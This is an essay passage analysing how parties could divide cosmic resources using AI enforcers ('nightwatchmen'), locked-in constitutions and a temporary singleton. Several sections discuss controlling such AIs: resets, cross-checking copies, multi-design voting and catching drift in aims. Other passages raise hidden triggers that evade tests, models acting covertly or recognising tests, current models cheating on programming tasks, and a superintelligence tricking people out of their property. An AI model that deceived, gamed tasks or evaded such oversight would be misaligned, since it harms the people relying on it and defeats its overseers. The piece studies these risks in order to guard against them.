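Before that, while everyone still lives around one star, neither side can count on surviving a surprise attack, and C's lead may be growing every year. Both sides have to rely mainly on deterrence during this period. It works best if B and C keep their strength nearly equal, hold enough protected weapons to retaliate, and place those weapons where they can't destroy the other side's in a single strike. The new colonies will face a second dangerous period when they land, because a rival's ship arriving a few years later could still take everything.

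## Writing rules that enforce themselves

C would be willing to promise B an even split, but B knows that C could break the promise once C was stronger. Between galaxies, any punishment would also arrive millions of years late. The parties could avoid both problems by giving enforcement to local machines whose only aim is to apply the rules. The parties would then need a locked-in constitution, a set of rules designed to stay in force indefinitely and resist change.

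### Storing rules for a billion years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that self-enforcing rules are possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, an institution could pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would choose to do this.

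Written rules age badly because they cover only the cases their writers thought of. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An AI that had spent years discussing unusual cases with a constitution's writers could answer for them later, and engineers could store an exact copy of that AI.

Exact storage relies on error correction, which in its simplest form is a majority vote. Suppose a constitution has one yes-or-no rule, stored as a single binary digit, and each copy of it has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any century. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip. The chance of that is

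3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about one in 3,400. A machine then has to compare the copies every century and overwrite the odd one out. If nobody does this for 10,000 years, each copy has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong, and the majority is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

| Copies, repaired every century | Chance of a wrong majority in one century | Expected errors in a million years | Expected errors in a billion years |
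|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.000004 | 0.004 |
| 21 | 3 in 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Longer texts need few extra copies. With 35 copies, a file of 10¹⁵ digits, enough to hold a large AI model many times over, has about one chance in 26,000 of any uncorrected error in a billion years. Existing error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage.

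These figures assume that the copies fail independently. More copies don't help if a shared cause, such as a fault in the repair software, corrupts them all in the same way. If the chance of such an error is one in a million per century, it is about 1 per cent over a million years, and about ten errors can be expected over a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would spread the copies over many sites, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. This protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a mistake in the original.

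### Keeping the interpreters loyal

Storing the rules perfectly doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep applying them as intended. It has to learn about a changing world, and learning might shift its aims. Its concepts might also change in meaning. For example, a rule against attacking another party's worlds may not settle whether a computer full of digital minds counts as a world.

The main remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the AI its founders approved whenever a hard case comes up, and ask it for a ruling. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

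A fresh copy knows nothing about the last million years, so someone has to brief it, and the briefing could decide the outcome. Suppose C wants to build a huge mirror near B's border and calls it a telescope. The AI official in charge has dealt with C for 50,000 years and sees no harm in it. The institution could start nine fresh copies, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the case. The briefings differ because identical copies given the same briefing would all make the same mistake.

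Any of three signs would suggest that the official has drifted: its ruling plainly contradicts the text; a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of the official's reasoning, is sure that it breaks a rule; or the verdict depends on the order in which the copies heard the arguments.

Resets can protect everyday work too. An AI that inspects cargo doesn't need long experience, so its operators can return it to a tested state every day. An AI that does need long experience can work under less experienced supervisors, which may not understand everything it does but can block anything catastrophic. When many systems vote, random drift in individual systems mostly cancels out.

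If some argument reliably leads the interpreters to reject the founders' rules, a cautious institution can choose a safe but second-best ruling and keep its AIs away from the argument. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or all technological progress. B could never accept that for its own people, since it still has to find out which lives are best, but it might accept it for an enforcer with a very short list of duties. B would also worry, as the three authors do, that constantly restarting and testing the AIs might be a serious wrong if they are conscious.

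All this depends on the strong assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and let it defend itself. The institution can then build more loyal AIs than all its opponents have, watch anyone who might threaten it, and stop people from leaving to build a rival elsewhere. The assumption holds if A, B and C all put their forces under the constitution. If C stays out and power is proportional to the shares, A and B have 60 per cent between them, which is far from the uncontested dominance the argument needs.

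The authors consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure that AI can be given the right aims and made to keep them. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent that this is possible.

### A treaty with its own army

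MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, give that AI control over the police and the military or make sure that both obey it, store copies of the AI in several places, and use the original to check later versions. Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, without a single ruler, but each would need proof that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries was loyal to the treaty.

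This would solve the problem of the promise for B and C. C could still become richer than B, but its own forces would refuse an order to attack. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same point more generally, arguing that parties who disagree can jointly design an AI that embodies their compromise, then give the AI the power to enforce that compromise.

Verification is so demanding because of the word "every". Suppose C hides one robot factory whose products obey only C, and the hidden force starts at a millionth the size of the official one. If it doubles every year, it will match the official force in 20 years. B therefore has to know what C's machines aim at and that it has seen all of them.

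*AI 2040* relies on an easier check. According to *Introducing Plan A*, American and Chinese inspectors jointly monitor the factories that make AI chips, and could track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Counting chips limits how much AI each side can run, but it doesn't reveal what any AI is trying to do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario pointed out another gap. If both governments knew of a newly discovered, very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could run many such systems in secret. Suppose C has all the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, and a new method known only to C makes each chip a hundred times as productive. Those hidden chips could then do about one and a half times as much work as all the counted ones.

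### What inspectors can establish in 2026

No existing method comes close to proving what an advanced AI aims at. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also says it could be wrong, because the models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, recognise tests more often than it thinks, or have harmful aims that appear only in situations nobody has tried.

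In October, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The parties to a settlement couldn't rely on that reason, because an AI strong enough to police a star system would be capable of causing a catastrophe.

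The terms of the review would not satisfy B either. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. If C could veto what B's inspectors published, B could learn nothing from their silence.

Ordinary safety tests are fragile too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with details as small as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Better tests would still miss some triggers for bad behavior. For example, an AI could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could check them instantly by multiplying them, but its testers might be unable to find them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising an AI whenever it meets an input of a kind nobody could test, and reading its internal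 computations directly. It argues that a wealthy institution could probably develop AI transparent enough for this. Until someone does, the parties to a permanent treaty would have to trust the AI that enforces it.

### Whether a superintelligence would respect a title

A treaty between B and C might not protect either of them from the AI itself. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property has always depended on force. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they could. A superintelligence able to keep the universe would have little reason to hand it to its makers, and if it wanted to follow legal formalities, it could trick people into signing everything away. Several AIs might respect each other's property because war would leave them worse off, but their arrangement would not include humans. A, whose people want ordinary human lives, would be the most exposed.

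Scott Alexander replied in the comments that an AI might simply keep following its company's specification, because changing course would be hard. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the specification in their own favour would have to get past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government. He also expected superintelligence to come soon after AI that works like a good remote employee, leaving little time to invent another approach. Critics answered that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they can't have absorbed their specifications very deeply, and that rules written for chatbots may not hold for something far more capable. Alexander accepted that no present method carries over to every situation. He said that if people survive, they will have found one that does, and he saw no reason why this approach was less likely to produce one than any other.

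The evidence from current models favors the critics. But their objection applies to an AI that doesn't already aim to uphold property law and has to decide whether to obey it. An enforcer would have protecting the parties' titles among its own aims. If its aims are what the parties intended, a title to a galaxy is as safe as any other rule. Otherwise, A's people face greater dangers than losing their titles.

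*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes another solution, which is to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Its game-theoretic models suggest that by default humans and AIs will each do best by disabling or destroying the other, even though the fight would badly harm both. These rights would let the two sides gain from small trades over the long run, which would give both a reason to keep the peace. This could work between rough equals, such as AIs acting for B and for C. But an enforcer stronger than everyone around it needs no trading partners, so the parties would still have to get its aims right.

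### Dangers that strong defences don't stop

B and C may still need an enforcer after their ships have landed, even if galaxies are easy to defend. Forethought argues that one badly run star system could do enormous harm. Its people could burn their resources in a race for whatever is still unclaimed, and the more secure they were at home, the harder it would be to stop them. They could also create suffering on a vast scale behind defences that no rescuer could break.

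Or they could destroy everyone. The best-known possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state. The change would spread as a bubble at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it reached, with no warning. Nobody knows whether physics allows it. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately at about 25 per cent. Self-copying warships are another possibility, though defenders might be able to stop them.

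Punishment can't deter people who are willing to die with everyone else, and after vacuum decay there would be nobody left to punish them. Distant supervision would also be too slow. Empires have held together with messages taking up to about three months, roughly as long as a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. But a message to Andromeda takes 2.5 million years. Anyone who wants to prevent these acts has to be there when they happen.

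### A guard on every probe

Forethought proposes that every probe carry a nightwatchman, an AI that enforces a short list of common rules wherever the probe settles. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* had mentioned such a guard only in passing, and Forethought turns the idea into a set of rules.

Every probe that leaves the Solar System has to carry a nightwatchman. The nightwatchmen must be ready before the first dangerous probe departs, because one sent later might never catch up. This may mean waiting, but a thousand-year delay would lose only about 0.00002 per cent of the reachable galaxies. Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or can't copy themselves, but the exemption for slow ones looks unsafe. A 30-gram seed travelling at 1 per cent of light speed needs about as much energy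 as a 10-megawatt power station produces in four hours. It would reach the nearest star in 420 years and could build a fast launcher there, unless a nightwatchman had arrived first.

From arrival onward, the nightwatchman must be stronger than everyone else in the system combined. It would probably have to control or inspect the first factories, since a replicator can build up the power of a whole star within decades. It would also have to watch for new AIs that might challenge it.

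Each colony's nightwatchman must stop any ship from leaving without a nightwatchman of its own. If every nightwatchman enforces this rule, every later colony will have one too, however many generations separate it from Earth. A single mistake could start a line of unguarded colonies, but they could spread only into systems that were still empty, so mistakes early in the settlement of space are much worse than late ones.

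The guards would also hold back ships that broke agreed limits on racing. In the contest where B and C each burn a quarter of a galaxy to win half of another, both end up with 0.75 galaxies. If a guard let each burn only 0.01, they would still split the new galaxy evenly, but each would end up with 0.99.

Bans on particular acts come next, and they would require the nightwatchman or a trusted delegate to check how people used their computers and other resources. Some bans are hard to define. The supplement to *AI 2040* says an advanced AI might need to think seriously to work out exactly what a ban on torture covers.

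Parties could also ask the guards to enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth devotes some of his resources to the happiest possible minds, and in return Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running those copies probably looks like any other computer. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps devoting resources to happy minds for more than 2 million years before he finds out. A guard in Andromeda could look inside the computer and make Andy keep his side of the bargain. Enforcement would also let B pay C to fill C's settled galaxies with happy people while C moved on to the next ones. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that guards might collect taxes for things like research or defence against aliens.

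Finally, the guards would accept updates from a legitimate authority, such as a new ban that everyone had voted for or a warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought hopes that few warnings will be necessary, because scientists should know most of the physics before the ships leave. Updates would arrive millions of years late, and eventually cosmic expansion would stop them from arriving at all. Accepting updates is also a security risk, because anyone who could forge one would control every guard it reached.

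### How rare a failure has to be

If each of *N* systems has a small chance *p* of going wrong at some point, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If each of 20 billion galaxies has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 20,000 will, and the chance that none will is effectively zero. The same arithmetic applies to the nightwatchmen.

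| Chance that a guard ever fails | Expected failures with one guard per galaxy | Expected failures with one guard per star |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2 | 10¹² |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.02 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 |

The last column assumes 10²² reachable stars. Forethought wants a guard in every inhabited star system and hopes for far fewer than one failure across the whole future, so its guards would have to meet roughly the standard in the bottom row.

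Only some of the rules need that standard. If one galaxy in a million fills with suffering, and B thinks such a galaxy is as bad as ten happy ones are good, B loses about a hundred-thousandth of the value of its future. That would be horrific for those who lived there, but the settlement would survive. With vacuum decay, one failure could destroy everything within reach. If each guard had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing to stop an attempt, and someone in every system eventually tried, one guard per galaxy would mean a 2 per cent chance that any guard failed. Multiplying that by Binder's 25 per cent gives a risk of about 0.5 per cent. With one guard per star, at least one would almost certainly fail, so the risk would return to 25 per cent. The parties could reduce the risk by allowing the necessary machinery in very few places.

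### What the guards would cost

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because the guards would be copies. Forethought concedes that a bug in all of them would be disastrous, since they would be stronger than everyone they guarded. Using different designs reduces this danger but makes it more likely that at least one design is bad. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every guard has the same design, the chance that they all fail is 1 per cent. If the parties use ten designs in different regions, the designs will almost certainly not all fail, but the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent, and one failure may be enough for vacuum decay.

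Mixing designs within each system would work better than mixing them between systems. If every probe carried guards of three designs that acted by majority vote, the vote would go wrong only if two of the designs were flawed, and the chance of that is about 0.03 per cent. As in the storage example, the vote's weak point is that designs that share training methods might share mistakes. A flawed guard might also attack the other two instead of merely voting wrongly.

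The guards would also have to watch people closely. Forethought thinks they might need to monitor every large industrial facility, and it accepts that some people would find life worse under the guards, whatever the guards did. It suggests matching the surveillance to the danger, because people can tolerate some tax evasion but no vacuum decay. Guards could also switch themselves off once expansion had isolated their galaxies from the rest. Most lives may come after that, in which case few people would ever live under surveillance. But nothing would then prevent mass suffering. As of 2026, nobody can guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code, and Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole scheme without that guarantee.

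Even a guard that works perfectly could enforce a bad code for ever. Forethought argues that a broad code that is hard to change could end moral progress, but that if the code is narrow or easy to change, people will find ways round it or rewrite it for their own ends. Limiting the number of votes on amendments lowers the risk that someone captures the process. Suppose that risk is one in a thousand at each vote. With a vote every million years for 100 billion years, one should expect about a hundred captures, and the first could abolish all later votes. With only ten votes in total, the risk of any capture is about 1 per cent.

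Those ten votes should come early, while the parties can still talk to each other and correct mistakes. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, and *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people could make a society more stable step by step as they became surer of what they wanted. A commenter on a forum copy of the nightwatchman proposal suggested a test in which people would get ten times as many resources as before, see what went wrong, and then move up another tenfold, instead of receiving their full shares at once. All of this would happen before anyone left the Solar System.

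Temporary rules have their own drawback. If B and C know that the treaty lapses in a century, each has a reason to spend that century getting stronger for the next negotiation. A review should therefore be able to change how the guards work without renegotiating the division.

### A minimal code for A, B and C

The three parties need fewer rules than Forethought proposes, because they have already divided the sky.

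| Rule | What the guards do | Who can change it after departure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may do anything that could destroy another party's territory | Control the machinery such acts need | All three together, and only to add new dangers |
| Nobody may create suffering on a large scale, or threaten to | Inspect large computers and colonies | Nobody |
| A keeps the Local Group, and B and C each keep their half of the rest | Stop ships and weapons from crossing a border without the owner's consent | The owner, by sale or gift, except that A can't give up the Local Group |
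| No machine that can copy itself may leave a system without guards | Inspect every launch | Nobody |
| Parties may register contracts for enforcement | Check that each side does what it promised | The parties to the contract |
| The guards may do nothing else | Check each other, using three separate designs | Nobody |

The code doesn't limit racing. Guards enforce the borders, so C gains nothing by reaching B's galaxies first, and if C burns its own galaxies for speed, A and B lose nothing. Leaving racing unrestricted should make the code much easier for C to sign. The code also has no tax, because C would object to paying for projects it didn't want, and those who do want them can use contracts. B could also use contracts to hold its own colonies to fixed territories, so that the more expansionist ones don't gradually take over.

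The ban on suffering deprives C of threats, which would have been its best weapon against B. In return, C gets secure title to half of everything outside the Local Group and protection from a suicidal neighbour. The parties should define suffering, with many worked examples, before they store the original interpreters. B has to be content with that definition, since nobody can change it later.

A needs protection from the guards themselves. If each party owned one of the three guard designs, guards loyal to B and C could outvote A's, so no party should own a design. Each party should be able to inspect all three and reject any of them. In the Local Group, the guards could confine themselves to launch sites, large power plants and big computers, and leave ordinary towns alone. A single rule should state all three parties' titles, so that no interpreter could drop A's without also dropping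 B's and C's.

The parties shouldn't give the guards overwhelming force until they can check the guards' aims much better than anyone can today. Until then, the same code could serve as a treaty within the Solar System, with human inspectors, limits on computing power and a review after each tenfold increase in resources. If a guard misbehaved at that stage, the parties could still switch it off.

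## Deciding whether a single top authority is needed

Under the minimal code, the guards in each system have more force than everyone around them, but nobody commands all the guards. Whether the parties also need a top authority depends partly on what such an authority is. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

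A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people enforced on one another. Followers of such a code would treat other followers better than outsiders, so once enough people had adopted it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. The members of a singleton can pursue quite different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A council that commanded all the forces of A, B and C would therefore be a singleton even if it only held the three to their shares. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies within reach.

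### Whether the guards already amount to one

The guards clearly have the supremacy that Bostrom describes, since nobody in any system can overpower them. They have less of the control he describes, because they enforce borders that the parties drew and, under the minimal code, collect no taxes. Bostrom also imagines a machine that maintains only a few background conditions, such as security, and that its subjects hardly notice. The guards fit that description well. But he counts a shared code as a singleton only if it produces coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society. Guards 100 million light-years apart need 200 million years to exchange a proposal and a reply, so they can hardly coordinate on anything new.

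States raise the same difficulty. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Similarly, one person could say that the guards make a singleton unnecessary and another that the guards are a singleton, even if both wanted the same machines on the same probes. The important disagreement is over whether anyone should be able to change the shares after the ships have left, which a capital could do but guards with a fixed code could not.

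The one good reason to want a single top authority is to keep the interpretation of rules consistent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, note that if every region interprets complicated rules for itself, the regions may acquire slightly different values and end up in conflict. A central interpreter would prevent this, but a guard in Andromeda that asked the Milky Way for a ruling would wait 5 million years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that civilisations that will meet again after a long separation carry the same stored procedure for settling differences. If B's and C's guards disagreed at a border after a billion years apart, the procedure could be to restart the original interpreters and ignore both sides' precedents.

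### What only a single authority could do

Bostrom thinks a world of many independent powers may be unable to prevent arms races, a race to colonise space, a takeover by whoever gets a decisive technology first, or evolution towards something nobody wants.

The argument for a single authority is strongest for early launches, because one successful launch is enough to upset the division. Suppose a thousand groups in the Solar System could each launch a self-copying seed, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Over a thousand years, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If an authority stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The parties could instead promise to police their own people, but B's police would have little reason to stop a B faction heading for C's galaxies. B's threat to launch in return deters C's government, but not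 a sect that C can't control.

People sometimes manage a shared resource without a ruler. Assadi cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's example of the fishing community in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and then each moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They did all the monitoring themselves, which was easy because a fisher who found someone else on his spot knew at once who had cheated. B could watch C's large launchers in much the same way while both live around one star, but it would probably miss a 30-gram seed.

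An authority would also solve the problem of shifting power. C can't credibly promise to leave B alone once C is stronger, but if a joint authority holds all the heavy weapons, C can get richer without becoming able to attack. This works only if the authority has a monopoly on force throughout the Solar System, so any treaty that solves the problem this way creates a singleton.

Nobody can punish some acts afterwards, such as setting off vacuum decay. These acts are a reason to have guards everywhere, but they are a weaker argument for a capital, because news of them would reach it too late.

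Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "singleton-like entity" to show that lasting stability is feasible, but they think stability plausibly doesn't require one. Values might stabilize on their own if technology stopped improving, people stopped dying of old age, anyone could easily give AI stable aims, and no set of aims brought a competitive advantage. The last condition is doubtful because C is willing to burn galaxies that B wants to use.

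### What strong defence leaves open

Parties that can easily defend their territory might still need an authority, because they can race to claim places that nobody is defending yet. Colonists race this way in Hanson's model of the frontier, even though he assumes that a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, however patient the invaders are.

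Defence will therefore protect B's galaxies once B has fortified them, but it won't help B get there first. Nor will it stop extortion.

### Why a capital would struggle to rule

Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* criticises central control, but first explains why people would want it. A world government might manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo all of that by setting their own rules and outcompeting industries at home, and they would also lower the status of whoever ran the centre. But distance makes it hard to require approval for what colonists do, and distant colonists can't take part in government as equals without slowing everything down. If a single group escapes and keeps expanding, it can cancel out every success at controlling the others.

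Hanson concludes that rulers who value their regulations may ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. A ban would suit A, since nearly everything it wants is near Earth, but B and C would lose almost everything they were promised in the division. B and C should therefore be wary of any authority that could ban expansion by majority vote, because its officials would have a motive of their own to side with A.

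Sending a governor and a garrison to each colony doesn't restore the capital's control. A reader of Hanson's post points out that even at 25 light-years, requests for new troops would take generations to fulfil, and asks why the garrison would obey orders from so far away. An AI garrison might not need orders if its only aim was to enforce the rules it left with, but it would then be a nightwatchman that didn't need a capital to direct it.

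### The authority as the main danger to the shares

A bad singleton does more damage than a bad state because it ruins a whole civilisation rather than one country. As Bostrom puts it, "all the eggs are in one basket". He lists some of the ways other states limit the damage from a badly run country: they may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on new technology, or show its people that life could be better. A singleton has no neighbours to do any of this, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it.

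Economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about tyranny in a 2005 Econlib post. A totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it, but to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders see the outside world, which weakens their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan called movement towards one the great political danger. Succession may matter less than he thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. Dictators usually fall first to other causes, such as coups and invasions. Under a world authority, AI soldiers that obeyed only the authority would prevent coups, and there would be nobody outside to invade it.

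In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that as a government faces less outside competition, political insiders become freer to fight over spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. He came to worry more about the case in *Beware Competent World Govt*, where a world government pursues the wrong goals effectively. Political scientist Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) warns that expansion into space could bring both wars between worlds and totalitarian rule. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford takes both risks seriously but argues that people may be able to mitigate them. Reducing both at once is hard because an authority strong enough to prevent the wars is also strong enough to impose totalitarian rule.

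The parties can compare the two risks roughly. Suppose that without an authority there is a one-in-five chance of war before the ships leave. The war would destroy half of everything and leave the rest to B or C, with equal chances. B can then expect

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.37

of all resources. An authority that prevented the war would secure B's full 0.40, unless someone captured it and took everything. B therefore gains from having an authority only if the chance of capture is below 7.5 per cent. The same goes for C. A has more reason to want one, because a war in the Solar System would probably destroy the ordinary human life it cares about. If the war would cost A everything, A is better off with the authority as long as the chance of capture is below 20 per cent.

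### Whether a singleton would last

In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant suggested that a stable singleton might already exist before anyone settled space, because the largest organised groups have controlled a growing share of the world's resources over time. Another replied that even a singleton would not escape competition. Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world for a time, and all remained subject to selection. The British Empire was highly inventive at its height, then stagnated and dissolved, and its former parts kept competing. On this view, an authority over everything in reach would still have to deal with errors, new problems and its own descendants. It would either keep getting more intelligent and powerful, or stagnate and break up, after which selection would resume among its parts.

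The historical examples are weak evidence about an authority run by AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman trace the fall of past governments to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellions. None of these would necessarily threaten an authority that has no outsiders, uses loyal machines and has little left to invent. The forum argument is stronger against an authority that tries to govern everything than against a guard with six rules, because the first must keep learning much more, and what it learns may change its aims.

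Even a very durable authority might last for only a small part of the time a settlement has to hold. Assadi points out that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before the Earth stops supporting life. That time is at least a billion years, so the government would cover at most a tenth of a per cent of it. If the authority alone enforced the borders, its collapse would put B and C back where they started, but spread over billions of galaxies. The collapse would change very little if every system already had its own guards.

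### When the choice closes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give independent colonisation as an example of lock-in. If many groups send out settlers in different directions, global coordination may become permanently infeasible. Hanson says the crucial period begins when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible, and ends when enough colonists with different aims are moving away so fast that threats and rewards from the centre no longer affect what they do.

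A central authority starts to lose contact with departing ships almost at once. If a ship leaves at 0.99 of light speed and the authority radios new orders a year later, the orders take 99 years to reach it. If the authority waits a century, they take 9,900 years, and the crew may ignore them anyway. Because nobody can set up a central authority after the ships have gone, but anyone can leave an existing one, the parties lose little by starting with a joint authority and ending it later, provided they can make it give up its power.

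A single top authority also needs everyone to join, which makes it hard to set up. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining a world government voluntarily than all of them, and notes that a coalition with 5 per cent of the world's output might have significant leverage over the rest if it had nuclear weapons. For launches, a much smaller holdout would be enough. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous when its opponents are strong. B should therefore press for a joint authority while it is still about as strong as C. If B waits until C is far ahead, C may prefer to become the authority itself.

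How long the authority should last is a separate question. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) attacks the proposal that humanity should spend a long period working out what is valuable before it uses the resources of space. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. Hanson's main reason, excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that many small, connected changes add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

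His objection applies fully to an authority that tries to keep every option open. A, B and C only need to stop anyone from taking the unclaimed galaxies, and can let culture, technology and most of the economy change freely. Even so, the longer an authority rules, the more time people have to capture it. The table assumes the chance of capture is the same each year.

| Length of the authority's rule | Chance of capture at 1 in 10,000 a year | Chance of capture at 1 in a million a year | Reachable galaxies lost by waiting |
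|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 400 |
| 1,000 years | 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 4,000 |
| 10,000 years | 63 per cent | 1 per cent | 40,000 |
| 1 million years | almost certain | 63 per cent | 4 million |

The losses in the last column hardly matter out of 20 billion galaxies, so the risk of capture should set the limit. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the cumulative risk passes B's 7.5 per cent after about 780 years and A's 20 per cent after about 2,200 years.

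### An authority that has to end itself

A temporary authority would take control of all heavy weapons, stop unauthorised launches, carry out the division, put tested guards on the probes and then disband. But nothing in this plan forces it to disband, and if it is a singleton, which Bostrom defines as able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, it can stay in power after its term ends.

Officials would be strongly tempted to keep the authority in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that central enforcement and constant checking of AI systems have large fixed costs. A society that had met those costs to stay stable for a few decades might make the arrangement last hundreds or thousands of times longer at little extra expense. Officials could also find respectable reasons to continue, such as a newly discovered danger or a guard design that needed another decade of tests.

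The parties can reduce the temptation by agreeing on the division first and having the authority only carry it out. Otherwise its officials could give galaxies to their friends, who would still hold them after the authority was gone.

They can also make its power expire by default. The authority's weapons could stop working at the end of a fixed term unless all three parties supplied new keys. The weapons should not need new keys during the term, because C could withhold its key and end the authority's rule just when C was strongest. Inspectors from all three parties would have to watch the weapons factories, since officials who meant to stay in power would need to build weapons without locks.

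The handover should be gradual. Suppose the authority transfers a tenth of its force to the Solar System's guards every year, and the guards answer to the code rather than to the authority. For the first five years the authority could still change its mind and win. After the sixth transfer the guards are stronger and can enforce the rest. The most dangerous moment is just before the guards become stronger, so the parties should have their own inspectors at every weapons site by then.

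Even if the authority refuses to disband, B and C will become too distant for it to rule, but A stays close to Earth and would remain in its power. B and C might not care much about that once they had left. The treaty should therefore keep their main fleets in the Solar System until the guards there have taken over, so that B and C, the two strongest parties, have a reason to insist that the authority disband.

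On a broad reading of Bostrom's definition, the parties would then have replaced one singleton with another, because the guards would hold all the force in the Solar System. But nobody could transfer A's galaxies to B by a vote.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Deterrence alone | Locked-in constitution with separate enforcers | Central singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for unclaimed resources | Discourages launches that others can see, but not hidden seeds | Guards inspect every launch | Stops most launches near home, but can't recall a ship that escapes |
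| Unequal growth | Fails if power shifts quickly; small regular transfers help | Guards stop wealth from turning into conquest | Can redistribute wealth, but only where messages and officials arrive in time |
| Attack and threats | Weak within one solar system; between galaxies, defence does most of the work, but neither stops extortion | Stops both if the guards work | Stops both near the centre, but could itself seize every share |
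| Drift in aims | No common enforcer can drift, but a party that drifts may attack or extort | A flaw shared by all the guards threatens every party, and nobody can recall them | Can correct its own mistakes, but capture or drift at the top affects everyone |
| What it needs at the start | Nearly equal forces and weapons that survive a first strike | Guards with verified aims on the first probes, and control of all launches until then | All major forces under one command, and lasting trust in whoever runs it |

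For A, B and C, deterrence is the only one of these available while they negotiate, and C's growth limits how long it can work. A permanent capital would suit all three badly, since B and C might never get permission to leave and A could never escape its reach. The constitution suits them best, but it needs a temporary authority to control launches and put the guards in place. If the risk of capture is 1 in 10,000 a year, a 200-year term would carry a total risk of 2 per cent, well below the limit for any of them.

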